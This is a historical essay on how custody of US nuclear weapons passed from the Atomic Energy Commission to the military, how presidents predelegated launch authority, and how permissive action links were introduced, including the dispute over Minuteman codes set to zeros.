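The dispersal plan for 1965 and 1966 left the AEC with 1,800 weapons, about 6 per cent of the total, at eight military-run storage sites. In July 1966 the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring these to the military too, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The two agencies spent months arguing over how to describe the AEC's remaining duties. President Johnson ordered the transfer on 10 February 1967, and the agencies signed a new stockpile agreement in March. The AEC continued to make the weapons,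 check their quality and modify them.

### The figures

Officials guarded the numbers closely. Under Eisenhower, the letters authorising each transfer left them blank, and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster kept them on a separate sheet. Censors removed custody figures from the released version of the Pentagon's history, but Wainstein and colleagues give the split between civilian and military custody for each year to 1959. For later years, the table uses Wellerstein's figures for the end of Eisenhower's presidency, the Pentagon's account of the last transfer, and the peak of 31,255 warheads reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

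| Year | AEC custody | Military custody | Total | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0% |
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 169 | 0% |
| 1950 | about 300 | 0 | about 300 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 438 | 2% |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 832 | 1% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1,161 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 1,630 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 2,280 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 3,620 | 38% |
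| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 5,828 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 7,402 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 12,305 | 68% |
| 1961 | – | – | about 18,000 | about 90% |
| 1966 | about 1,800 | – | about 30,000 | about 94% |
| 1967 | 0 | 31,255 | 31,255 | 100% |

In 1955 the military held 781 of the 2,280 weapons, or 34 per cent, and the AEC held the other 1,499. The same calculation for 1959 gives the military 68 per cent, but the Pentagon's history says in one passage that it had received about 82 per cent by then. The higher figure may include weapons that Eisenhower had authorised for transfer but the AEC had not yet delivered.

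The AEC had more weapons in 1959 than in any earlier year in the table, but its share fell because the stockpile grew by about 10,000 weapons between 1955 and 1959 and the armed forces took about three-quarters of the increase. For most of the period, the military gained its majority more from new production than from taking weapons the AEC already held.

The percentages count every weapon equally, but from 1955 to early 1959 the AEC had legal custody of the most powerful ones, so the military's share of the total explosive power was probably smaller than its share of the weapons. The percentages also follow legal custody. Because officers were looking after the AEC's weapons at the bases from 1957, the military physically possessed more than its column shows.

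### Why the armed forces won

Wellerstein attributes the shift to three connected changes: the Cold War became more dangerous, the AEC resisted less after Lilienthal left, and the weapons became harder to divide between two owners. The military's growing skill also mattered because it removed the AEC's best practical argument. But that skill does not explain the timing, since the forces were competent by 1950 and did not hold most of the weapons until 1958.

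Crises explain only some of the timing. Truman refused to give the military custody of the weapons during the Berlin blockade but gave way during the Korean War. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, the American stockpile had grown about fivefold, and trained soldiers were available to look after it. In his 2025 book, Wellerstein also describes how the war wore away Truman's earlier optimism, according to a review by S-USIH, the Society for U.S. Intellectual History.

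The largest transfers came between 1954 and 1959, when the United States was not at war. A lasting fear of surprise attack seems to have driven them more than any single crisis did. That fear grew as missiles replaced bombers and the time for a decision shrank from hours to minutes. By the 1960s many warheads were mounted on missiles in silos and submarines. According to the Pentagon's history, the danger of slowing these forces down was a main reason officials finally accepted military custody.

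The removable capsule made the transfer gradual, and Wainstein and colleagues call the capsule the key to the outcome. Sealed-pit weapons later ended the compromise that the capsule had allowed. But weapon design was itself a choice, as Wellerstein argues.

The treatment of the National Guard supports him. In the late 1960s state Guard units manned more than half of the active air-defence sites in the continental United States, many of them with nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. The Guardsmen did not work for the Department of Defense and so could not have custody of the warheads. The department stationed a small federal detachment at each site to control access to the arming plug, a removable part without which the warhead could not detonate. The government could therefore still divide a sealed-pit weapon between two organisations, and it did so when it wanted to keep control from someone.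 A plug would be easier to copy than a plutonium capsule, so AEC custody of plugs would have been a weaker check than its custody of capsules. It would also have slowed launches, and the Pentagon argued that on some missiles removing a vital part would cause too much delay.

The AEC lost the will to keep custody. It proposed the transfers of March 1950 and July 1966 itself, and in 1951 it offered more than the Joint Chiefs would accept. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), describes an "inexorable shift" in the commission's aims between 1947 and 1952, from hopes for peaceful atomic energy to the production of weapons. An agency whose main business was supplying the military had less reason to oppose it over storage. The commission did resist in 1955 and won the 600-kiloton line, but that success lasted less than four years. This suggests that a more determined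 AEC could have slowed the transfer but probably not stopped it, since the president could overrule the commission.

In the House in February 1960, Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, blamed a "gradual step-by-step surrender" to military pressure and the growing number and variety of weapons. "Step-by-step" fits the record well, because several of the compromises created a problem that the next transfer solved. For example, empty bombs stored overseas needed capsules. Civilian custody of the largest bombs interfered with alerts, so officers became the custodians, and after that, refusing a full transfer would have protected little. "Surrender" fits the AEC's own proposals less well, because the commission made them without much pressure.

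## Who could order nuclear use if the president could not be reached?

While the armed forces were gaining custody of the bombs, the president kept the authority to order their use. From 1956, however, Eisenhower gave senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him first, a practice known as predelegation. Kennedy and Johnson kept it, and the government released the first documents about it only in 1998.

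### NSC 30

After Nagasaki, the only rule on who could order an atomic attack was Truman's instruction of 10 August 1945 that nobody use a third bomb without his permission. He had done little to direct the earlier attacks. Stimson approved the strike order, and Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference", according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* (The President and the Bomb).

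The instruction covered one enemy in one war, and for three years nobody replaced it with a general policy. The gap was easy to overlook because the AEC had custody of the bombs and the services could not get one unless the president ordered its release. When General Hoyt Vandenberg, the future Air Force chief of staff, drew up plans for an atomic strike force in early 1946, he could write only that someone at a very high level, "probably" the president, would choose the targets and the time.

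In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, asked the National Security Council who had the power to authorise an attack. He suggested that the Joint Chiefs might act on their own initiative, or that the decision might belong to the president or "some other agent of the Government". The State Department had never officially considered the question. According to *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, from The President and the Bomb, the State Department official Edmund Gullion could not see who could have the authority except the president, the council and the Joint Chiefs, but he did not say whether they would have to agree.

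The National Security Council answered in September with a paper, NSC 30. It concluded that the armed forces must plan to use atomic weapons, that the "Chief Executive" would decide whether to use them in a war, and that no one should decide in advance whether or when he would do so. Nearly all its reasoning concerned the last point. The council feared that the Soviet Union might attack if its leaders heard that Washington was even considering restraint, and it did not want the American public to face the moral question before an emergency. NSC 30 gave almost no argument for choosing the president over the Joint Chiefs, and it made no provision for a president who was dead or out of contact.

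Wellerstein notes that Truman approved the paper only tacitly. In November 1950 his press office announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the use of the bomb, but there was no such law. The custody agreement of 1952 added the Secretary of Defense to the chain of command. The president would authorise the secretary to use the weapons, and the secretary was to pass the order on. The agreement gave him no right to refuse it.

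### Eisenhower's advance permissions

Eisenhower first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons for air defence. In 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised him that air defences must engage Soviet bombers as soon as warning systems detected them, far from their targets, which left too little time to ask the president. The panel recommended nuclear warheads as the main air-defence weapon and "advance authority" for their instant use. It thought the risk to people on the ground was small, because the warheads would explode high up and their combined power would be about that of one strategic bomb. These arguments appear in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

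On 18 April 1956, Eisenhower agreed to let his forces use atomic weapons against aircraft attacking the United States or its territories, including in the air-defence zones off the coasts. He also approved emergency transfers of custody that month. The permission to use the weapons came more than eight months before the first suitable one, the Genie rocket, entered service. By 1961, air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

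On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much wider authorisation. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written the following year by James Lay, then the National Security Council's executive secretary, set out its terms. The authorisation covered attacks on the United States by sea, attacks by the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" on American forces abroad or in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It could extend down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower.

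Wellerstein (2020), in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, describes a version from that February that let a commander use nuclear weapons if he tried and failed to get a decision from the president, or if he judged there was no time to get one. He was not to respond to minor attacks, could use only as many weapons as he needed, and had to report immediately. Acting without trying to reach the president was riskier, because the officer who wanted to fire would also judge whether he had time to ask.

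The 1957 authorisation could not take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. This took more than two years. In June 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the instructions were bound to leak, and that allied governments might then restrict American weapons on their soil or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody. He also thought that giving the power to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", as William Burr (2001) recounts in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

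Lay found several unresolved problems in the August 1958 draft. It defined an attack as a "major hostile assault" that immediately and vitally threatened the United States or its major forces, but gave the example of a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Sino-Soviet Bloc. Lay asked whether a Middle Eastern country's submarine or aircraft might attack American forces during a war in that region. Under the draft, a commander might have responded to such an attack by using nuclear weapons against the wrong country.

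Eisenhower raised similar doubts that December. He asked whether a commander would destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He also mentioned the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, confirmed that the instructions also covered non-nuclear attacks, provided they threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Eisenhower kept the paper for further study, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State*. At the same meeting he resisted letting the power pass to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval, although the 1957 authorisation had allowed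 for commanders at that level.

### The 1959 instructions

Eisenhower approved the final instructions late in 1959, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent separate versions to the commanders concerned, including the heads of Strategic Air Command (SAC) and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Under the *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the permission applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or someone acting in his place. It ended as soon as the commander could reach either of them, and he had to make sure that nobody assumed the power through accident or misinformation.

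The rules for retaliation were stricter. Before ordering it, a commander had to confirm through set procedures that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened and find that he could not reach the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Chiefs expected the president to know as much about an attack as the Pentagon did, and so to give the order himself unless communications had failed. The Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation if he could not contact the president or a successor, according to the National Security Archive (2001).

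In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the plans in force, which were essentially the same as in 1959. The table is based on the National Security Archive's account of his summary.

| Situation | What commanders could do | Need to consult the president |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threatening the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
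| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack | Make every effort consistent with preserving the command |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory | Make every effort consistent with preserving the command |

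The conditions were narrower than the title of the political scientist Peter Roman's study, "Ike's Hair Trigger", suggests. But they gave commanders a lot of discretion when American forces abroad were attacked. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed the Americans in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war after deciding for himself that he had no time to wait. Burr thinks Eisenhower tolerated this because he did not expect Soviet leaders to destroy their own country by attacking.

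### What Johnson kept and changed

On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration, General Goodpaster showed him a book of the existing advance authorisations. The book was in the president's emergency satchel, the forerunner of the "football" briefcase that accompanies the president today (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Kennedy left the authorisations in force. In March 1964 Johnson approved an updated version, code-named Furtherance, which he understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

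Johnson's meeting with the Joint Chiefs that month showed confusion about which civilian would take over. According to an aide's notes, the power would pass to the vice president and, if there was none, to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, because Johnson had held that office until Kennedy's assassination. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) points out that the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. An adviser later recommended, in a draft memorandum from the National Security Archive (2022), that the president and vice president coordinate their travel so that one of them was always at the seat of government and within instant reach.

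The later instructions also required a much larger attack than the 1959 text implies. The Joint Chiefs had told the head of Strategic Air Command to retaliate against "the enemy identified as responsible". Under Furtherance, commanders acting for a missing president would strike the whole Sino-Soviet bloc. In March 1964 Goodpaster explained that this meant every communist state allied with Moscow or Beijing, but not Yugoslavia. The released documents do not show when or why the target widened, because censors removed most of the 1964 instructions.

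By then the president could choose to spare China or certain Eastern European countries under the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war. A general acting in his place had no such option until 1968, according to the National Security Archive (2018). Until then, the general was under orders to carry out the full attack, even though he had less democratic authority than the president to start a nuclear war.

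Johnson's advisers proposed to fix this on 14 October 1968. Under the old orders, any attack, even a small or accidental one, could bring a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The new orders allowed a limited response against one country and required a conventional response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the old arrangement "dangerous," according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968). The service chiefs at the meeting agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day, after leaving the flaw in place for more than four years. The released documents contain no explanation for the delay.

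### Four decades of secrecy

General Earle Partridge, who commanded the country's air defences, disclosed the air-defence permission almost at once. In September 1957 he told *U.S. News and World Report* that the president had approved the use of any weapon against hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". Few people noticed until the *New York Times* cited the interview a year later. The Pentagon then found that it had cleared the remarks itself, and issued stricter rules against discussing the subject.

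The wider instructions stayed secret much longer. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about delegation to commanders, and Johnson denied there was any. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. Even officials who wrote top-secret studies of how well command systems would survive an attack could not discuss the instructions freely.

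The historian David Rosenberg referred to the predelegation instructions in print in 1983. The first official documents came out in March 1998. That month, unnamed sources told the *Los Angeles Times* that some elements of predelegation still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Eisenhower's instructions followed in 2001 with passages missing, apparently because the Pentagon objected that those passages related to current war plans. The notes of the 1968 meeting came out in full only in 2012, after nine years of requests and appeals. Burr wrote that year that the public still did not know whether predelegation survived in some form.

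### Why presidents appointed deputies

The case for predelegation is that if only the president can order nuclear use, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing him or cutting his communications. The enemy would then have a strong reason to try, and the thousands of weapons in military custody would deter it less. Letting deputies act without him removes that reason.

This argument works only if the enemy knows or suspects that the deputies exist. American presidents gave up much of the deterrent value of the wider instructions by keeping them secret. But secrecy protected relations with allies, which had been Dulles's concern, and retaliation would still have been possible if deterrence failed.

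Each deputy is also another person who can start a nuclear war. If a surprise attack has an even chance of cutting off each of seven commanders, the chance that it cuts off all seven is less than one in a hundred, so retaliation is nearly certain. But if each commander has one chance in a thousand of wrongly deciding in a crisis that the conditions for firing have arisen, the chance that at least one does so is about seven in a thousand. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculations hold only if the commanders' failures are independent, whereas one false warning could mislead several of them at once. Pakistan faces the same trade-off with a smaller arsenal and less warning time.

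Eisenhower relied on his commanders' discipline to keep the second risk low, and no commander is known to have abused the permission. Delegation could still go wrong if civilians forgot what they had allowed. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, senior defence officials wanted to use only conventional weapons against any bomber attack. They did not realise how completely the air-defence plans relied on nuclear ones, according to the National Security Archive's summary of research by the historian Christopher Bright.

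A government can instead extend the line of civilians who could order nuclear use. *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a report on this approach, under which the power to release the weapons belongs to the presidency alone and does not pass down the military chain of command. Under that view, an attack that killed the president and all seventeen legal successors would leave nobody clearly entitled to order retaliation. Officials under Carter and Reagan drew up elaborate plans to keep some successor alive. The plans may have replaced predelegation, or they may exist alongside it. Coded locks later made it possible to limit what commanders could do without permission, though a deputy who might have to act alone would need the codes.

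### One civilian

Today, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. He does not have to consult or even inform the Secretary of Defense or Congress, as Markey and Lieu (2025) stress in *Sen. Markey, Rep. Lieu Statement on President Trump Assuming Control*. The secretary does not have to agree, though many people believe otherwise. This rule grew out of Truman's order after Nagasaki, NSC 30 and later presidential directives, and Congress never wrote it into law. Its defenders now usually cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief, an argument that appeared only after the practice was established. A president could require a second person's consent by directive, and he or a successor could drop that requirement the same way.

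Americans still describe this arrangement as civilian control. When Boris Yeltsin suggested in 1994 that he and Bill Clinton get rid of their nuclear briefcases, Clinton objected that his, the "football," was an important symbol of civilian control of the military, according to another collection from the National Security Archive (2018). In 1946 the phrase had meant both custody by a civilian commission and a decision by the president, but after 1967 it meant only the president's decision.

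Military planners also narrowed the president's choices in practice. Officers in Nebraska wrote the detailed war plans with little outside scrutiny, and Burr notes that they disregarded guidance from Carter and Reagan to include limited options and ways of sparing cities. In 1969 the smallest attack in the plan would have used about 1,750 nuclear weapons against Soviet nuclear forces. Civilian officials in the Pentagon gained some control over the planning only in the mid-1980s.

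Members of Congress have proposed two main ways to add a second decision-maker, both of which would apply only to a first strike. The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Edward Markey introduced with six colleagues, would forbid spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies. The version in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (2019) was less strict, as it would have let the president decide alone whether such an attack had occurred.

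The second proposal would require less of Congress. Rep. Scott Peters' *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025* would make the Secretary of Defense certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal. Certification would be much faster than a declaration of war, but the president can dismiss a secretary who refuses. Even the AEC's commissioners, who were better protected against dismissal, could not keep the bombs from the president.

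Neither approach has become law. Markey and Lieu have introduced versions of their bill in successive Congresses. The House version of January 2025 had not advanced beyond referral to two committees, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The war with Iran has made the question more urgent. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that President Trump showed many of the psychological traits that could lead to unwise nuclear use. They appealed to senior officials as well as to Congress. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* that by the start of November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

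A law banning first use of nuclear weapons might not be enough to prevent it. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, accuse Trump of already defying Congress and disregarding constitutional limits on war. If a president ignored a ban on first use in the same way, the officers who received his order would have to judge for themselves that it was illegal and refuse to carry it out.

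## What are permissive action links, and did they restore civilian control?

By 1960, allied fighter-bombers stood on European runways loaded with American nuclear bombs, ready to take off within fifteen minutes. American law barred foreign governments from possessing such weapons, but little more than an American custodian beside the aircraft kept the bombs under American control. The government responded with the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. People far from a weapon could now prevent its use by withholding the code, as the AEC's custodians had once done by keeping the capsules. But the armed forces kept custody of the weapons, and some American forces went without the locks for decades.

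### Fifteen-minute alert

In December 1957 the NATO governments agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use. The allies would supply the aircraft, missiles and crews and protect the storage sites from outside attack. American detachments would keep the warheads until NATO's supreme commander, an American general, released them in a war. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the United States counted as having custody if "it would take an act of force" to get a weapon without authorisation, though nobody specified how much force.

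This definition worked tolerably well for weapons that did not have to be ready quickly. The custodian of an Honest John, a short-range missile, could keep its arming plug even after the crew had attached the warhead. The longer-range Thor and Jupiter missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey had to be ready sooner, so their warheads stayed mounted. An American officer and an allied officer each held a launch key, and a launch required both keys.

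Custody was harder to maintain for aircraft on alert, because their bombs were already complete and loaded, which left the custodian few parts to withhold. In January 1960 the supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, decided to put allied strike aircraft on alert with complete weapons aboard, and the procedures took effect in July. He authorised two aircraft per squadron for the allies he thought capable, and by 1962 the usual number was four.

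American officials disagreed about whether the United States still possessed a bomb loaded on an ally's aircraft. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought that custody became joint as soon as the aircraft carried the bomb, and he proposed changing the law to permit it. Chet Holifield, then the committee's acting chairman, could accept a loaded aircraft on the ground, which he compared to a bunker with a soldier guarding it. He thought the United States lost possession once the aircraft took off, and that the president had no power to allow takeoff before fighting began. The State and Defense Departments held that the existing controls satisfied the law, and that the president could let the aircraft take off if an attack was imminent.

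Anderson's view fits the two-key missiles best, because either the American officer or the ally could prevent a launch. Ramey also concluded that the United States had joint possession at most, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, a paper he wrote in 1960 while on the committee's staff. He complained that the Pentagon still classified the two-key system as secret after newspapers had printed photographs of it, including one of an Air Force major with his key. The secrecy made it hard for Congress to debate the system.

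### The Holifield report

In November and December 1960 Holifield and four colleagues from the Joint Committee visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, to see the weapons. An AEC commissioner and consultants from the weapons laboratories went with them. In February the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent Kennedy the results with a letter that warned of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under a "fictional" custody system.

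The subcommittee was harsher in its full report, accusing the State and Defense Departments of having "failed to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act". Defense officials had assured Congress in 1958 that the nuclear parts of bombs and warheads would stay separate from aircraft and missiles, but the two were kept together on alert. The departments had also made many of the arrangements through secret executive agreements, avoiding the procedure under which Congress could review and veto military cooperation with an ally. The subcommittee asked the departments either to stop or to openly propose changing the law.

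The Pentagon had a partial defence against the accusation of concealment. According to its history, the committee had known of the NATO stockpile plan from the outset, and members had accepted the definition of custody at hearings in early 1960. The accusation is strongest for the alert, because nobody told the committee promptly about Norstad's decision. Holifield was still angry in September 1962, when he told a closed hearing that most of Congress believed the government was following the law, while "actually it is being avoided and evaded". In the transcript, from the National Security Archive, he also described the American role at some bases as "just a token custody".

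At the same hearing, Holifield traced the idea of a lock to the inspection trip. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the subcommittee, had suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans, in case local forces seized the weapons in something like a "Colonel's Revolt". The AEC's laboratories began work soon after the group returned. Sandia showed Congress a prototype electro-mechanical lock in the spring of 1961, according to the doc.surf encyclopedia entry *Permissive action link*. The device was first called a "proscribed action link", but military leaders changed the name because it implied that the device existed to forbid officers to act.

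### Kennedy's halt and the order for locks

Kennedy received the report less than a month after taking office. Eisenhower had authorised the dispersal of weapons four days before leaving the White House, and the AEC had already told Kennedy that it would hold them back. The commission objected to sending more weapons to Western Europe, and it thought that moving weapons from its own sites to military ones was eroding civilian control. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, disagreed that a transfer to his department eroded it. In May 1961 Kennedy released the weapons meant for American forces but not those meant for allies.

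Kennedy wondered whether American control of the weapons in Europe "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. His officials also worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic might try to fire one. But the halt ended before the locks were ready. In April 1962 Kennedy approved about 1,000 more warheads for allied forces, which already had about 500. Gilpatric told the Joint Committee on 1 May that the United States had sold its allies the aircraft and missiles and now felt obliged to provide warheads for them. He conceded that this was putting the cart before the horse. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), the record of that meeting, shows he confirmed that no locks would be in place before the warheads went out. The number of warheads for allied forces roughly tripled under the custody arrangements that Holifield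 had called fictional.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the choices for locks on 29 May. His memorandum accompanies Kennedy's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as National Security Action Memorandum 160. Wiesner thought a lock might serve any of four aims:

- stopping a psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
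- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it

He judged that existing precautions already partly achieved the first aim and that available equipment could not fully achieve the last. His review did not cover the legal question that had started the argument. The table gives his five options, with the AEC's estimates of time and cost.

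| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces, including those for British systems based in Britain | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
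| 4 | As option 3, plus American forces' weapons dispersed to NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| 5 | As option 4, plus American forces' weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June Kennedy chose the fifth option, which took the programme well beyond the worry about allies by putting locks on weapons that only Americans handled. It did not cover submarines, or long-range bombers and missiles in the United States.

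Holifield now thought Kennedy was going too far. He told the September hearing that the committee had wanted protection against saboteurs and spies in allied countries, and that locks on American ships might cause needless delay. According to the Pentagon's history, however, his own subcommittee had recommended locks on all weapons in NATO Europe. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed with him about weapons held only by American forces. He feared an attack might destroy a headquarters or cut communications and leave American troops with weapons they could not fire, so that "we can be disarmed in effect". This concern was reasonable in 1962, as the subcommittee had found one base in Europe that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

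Wiesner had anticipated this objection. He pointed out that any system of control needs a way to send an order to fire, and that the code could be sent the same way. In an emergency, commanders could also give the code to the American custodian with the unit, which would return both readiness and control to their levels before the locks.

### How the locks work

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch in the path of the signals that prepare a weapon to detonate. The weapon will not arm until the switch receives the right code, even if the crew does everything else correctly.

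Wiesner described two kinds of lock. Longer-range missile warheads and most bombs would get an electro-mechanical lock that accepted a preset number. As a stopgap, bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would stay in safes designed to destroy their contents. He had no device ready for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might take close to the front, where an enemy could most easily capture it.

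Engineers later sorted the coded switches into categories. Category A, used on the Pershing missile's warhead, and Category B, which aircrews could operate from the cockpit, each had a single four-digit code. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) writes that later codes had six or twelve digits. Bellovin, a computer-security researcher, worked from published and declassified documents. He adds that recent models accept different codes for different jobs, such as arming a group of weapons, testing them or changing the code. They also permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong entries.

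The limit on wrong entries makes a short code useful. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. The real limit is not public, but if a weapon allowed five different guesses at a random code before disabling itself, the chance of success would be 1 in 2,000. With ten guesses, it would be 1 in 1,000. Five guesses would have a 1 in 200,000 chance against a six-digit code and a 1 in 200 billion chance against a twelve-digit code. Longer codes matter more when many weapons are at risk. Somebody who seized ten weapons with separate four-digit codes, and had five guesses at each, would have about a 1 in 200 chance of guessing at least one.

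These odds apply only to somebody who does not know the code and does not work where somebody has written it down.

### The forces that went without

According to Bellovin, the armed forces disliked the locks because officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust its own troops and feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. They eventually accepted the locks, partly because locked short-range weapons could be stationed near the front in Germany with less risk that Soviet troops would capture usable bombs.

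The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) shows that Kennedy's officials wanted the work done quickly. The AEC had expected to finish by August 1964, but Bellovin reports that in 1974 some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks. That year, the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over American nuclear weapons, much the kind of danger Agnew had described fourteen years earlier. In 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had meant as a stopgap.

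Missile submarines were the last to get the locks, in about 1997. A submarine at sea is hard for an ally or a mob to seize, so the original reason for the locks hardly applied. Lemnitzer's objection also applied most strongly to the Navy, because it is hard to get messages to a submerged submarine. Bellovin gives a rate of one bit a minute for extremely low frequency radio, one of the few signals that penetrate deep water. A crew that could not receive a code could not retaliate, and the submarines' main purpose was to retaliate after an attack had destroyed everything else. But because crews needed no code, they could in principle have fired without an order, and for over thirty years only their own procedures and discipline prevented this. Britain reasoned similarly and never put such locks on its submarine missiles.

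### The Minuteman codes

The best-known argument about nuclear codes concerns Minuteman, the land-based missile that made up the largest part of the American long-range force from the 1960s. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) says he asked Robert McNamara about the missile's locks three decades later. McNamara believed he had personally seen to their installation as Secretary of Defense, and was "absolutely shocked and outraged" to learn that Strategic Air Command had set them all to zeros. Blair wrote that the launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had dialled in any other digit by mistake. He thought the command worried more that a lock might delay a wartime launch than that somebody might launch without orders.

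After the story spread in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military about it. The military replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the exchange.

In response, Blair (2015) cited a technical manual in force in June 1973, with instructions for crews to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That wording alone could allow a different setting in war, but he reported that the launch checklist had no step for entering another code. Crews only had to turn a switch beside the digits before turning their launch keys. A revised manual from March 1978 included a step for entering an unlock code.

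Blair's most useful evidence is Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977. The command wanted to let one member of a two-person crew sleep on duty, and needed to make sure that the other could not launch alone. Its solution was "removing the launch enable code" from the underground launch centre and sending it with the order to fire, so the code must have been in the launch centre until then. All these quotations come from him, but they are specific enough for others to check. The sentence of denial that Nextgov quoted gives no alternative account of what the switches did. He was probably right about the zeros, but the exact digits matter less than the fact that, before 1977, crews did not need to receive a code from anyone.

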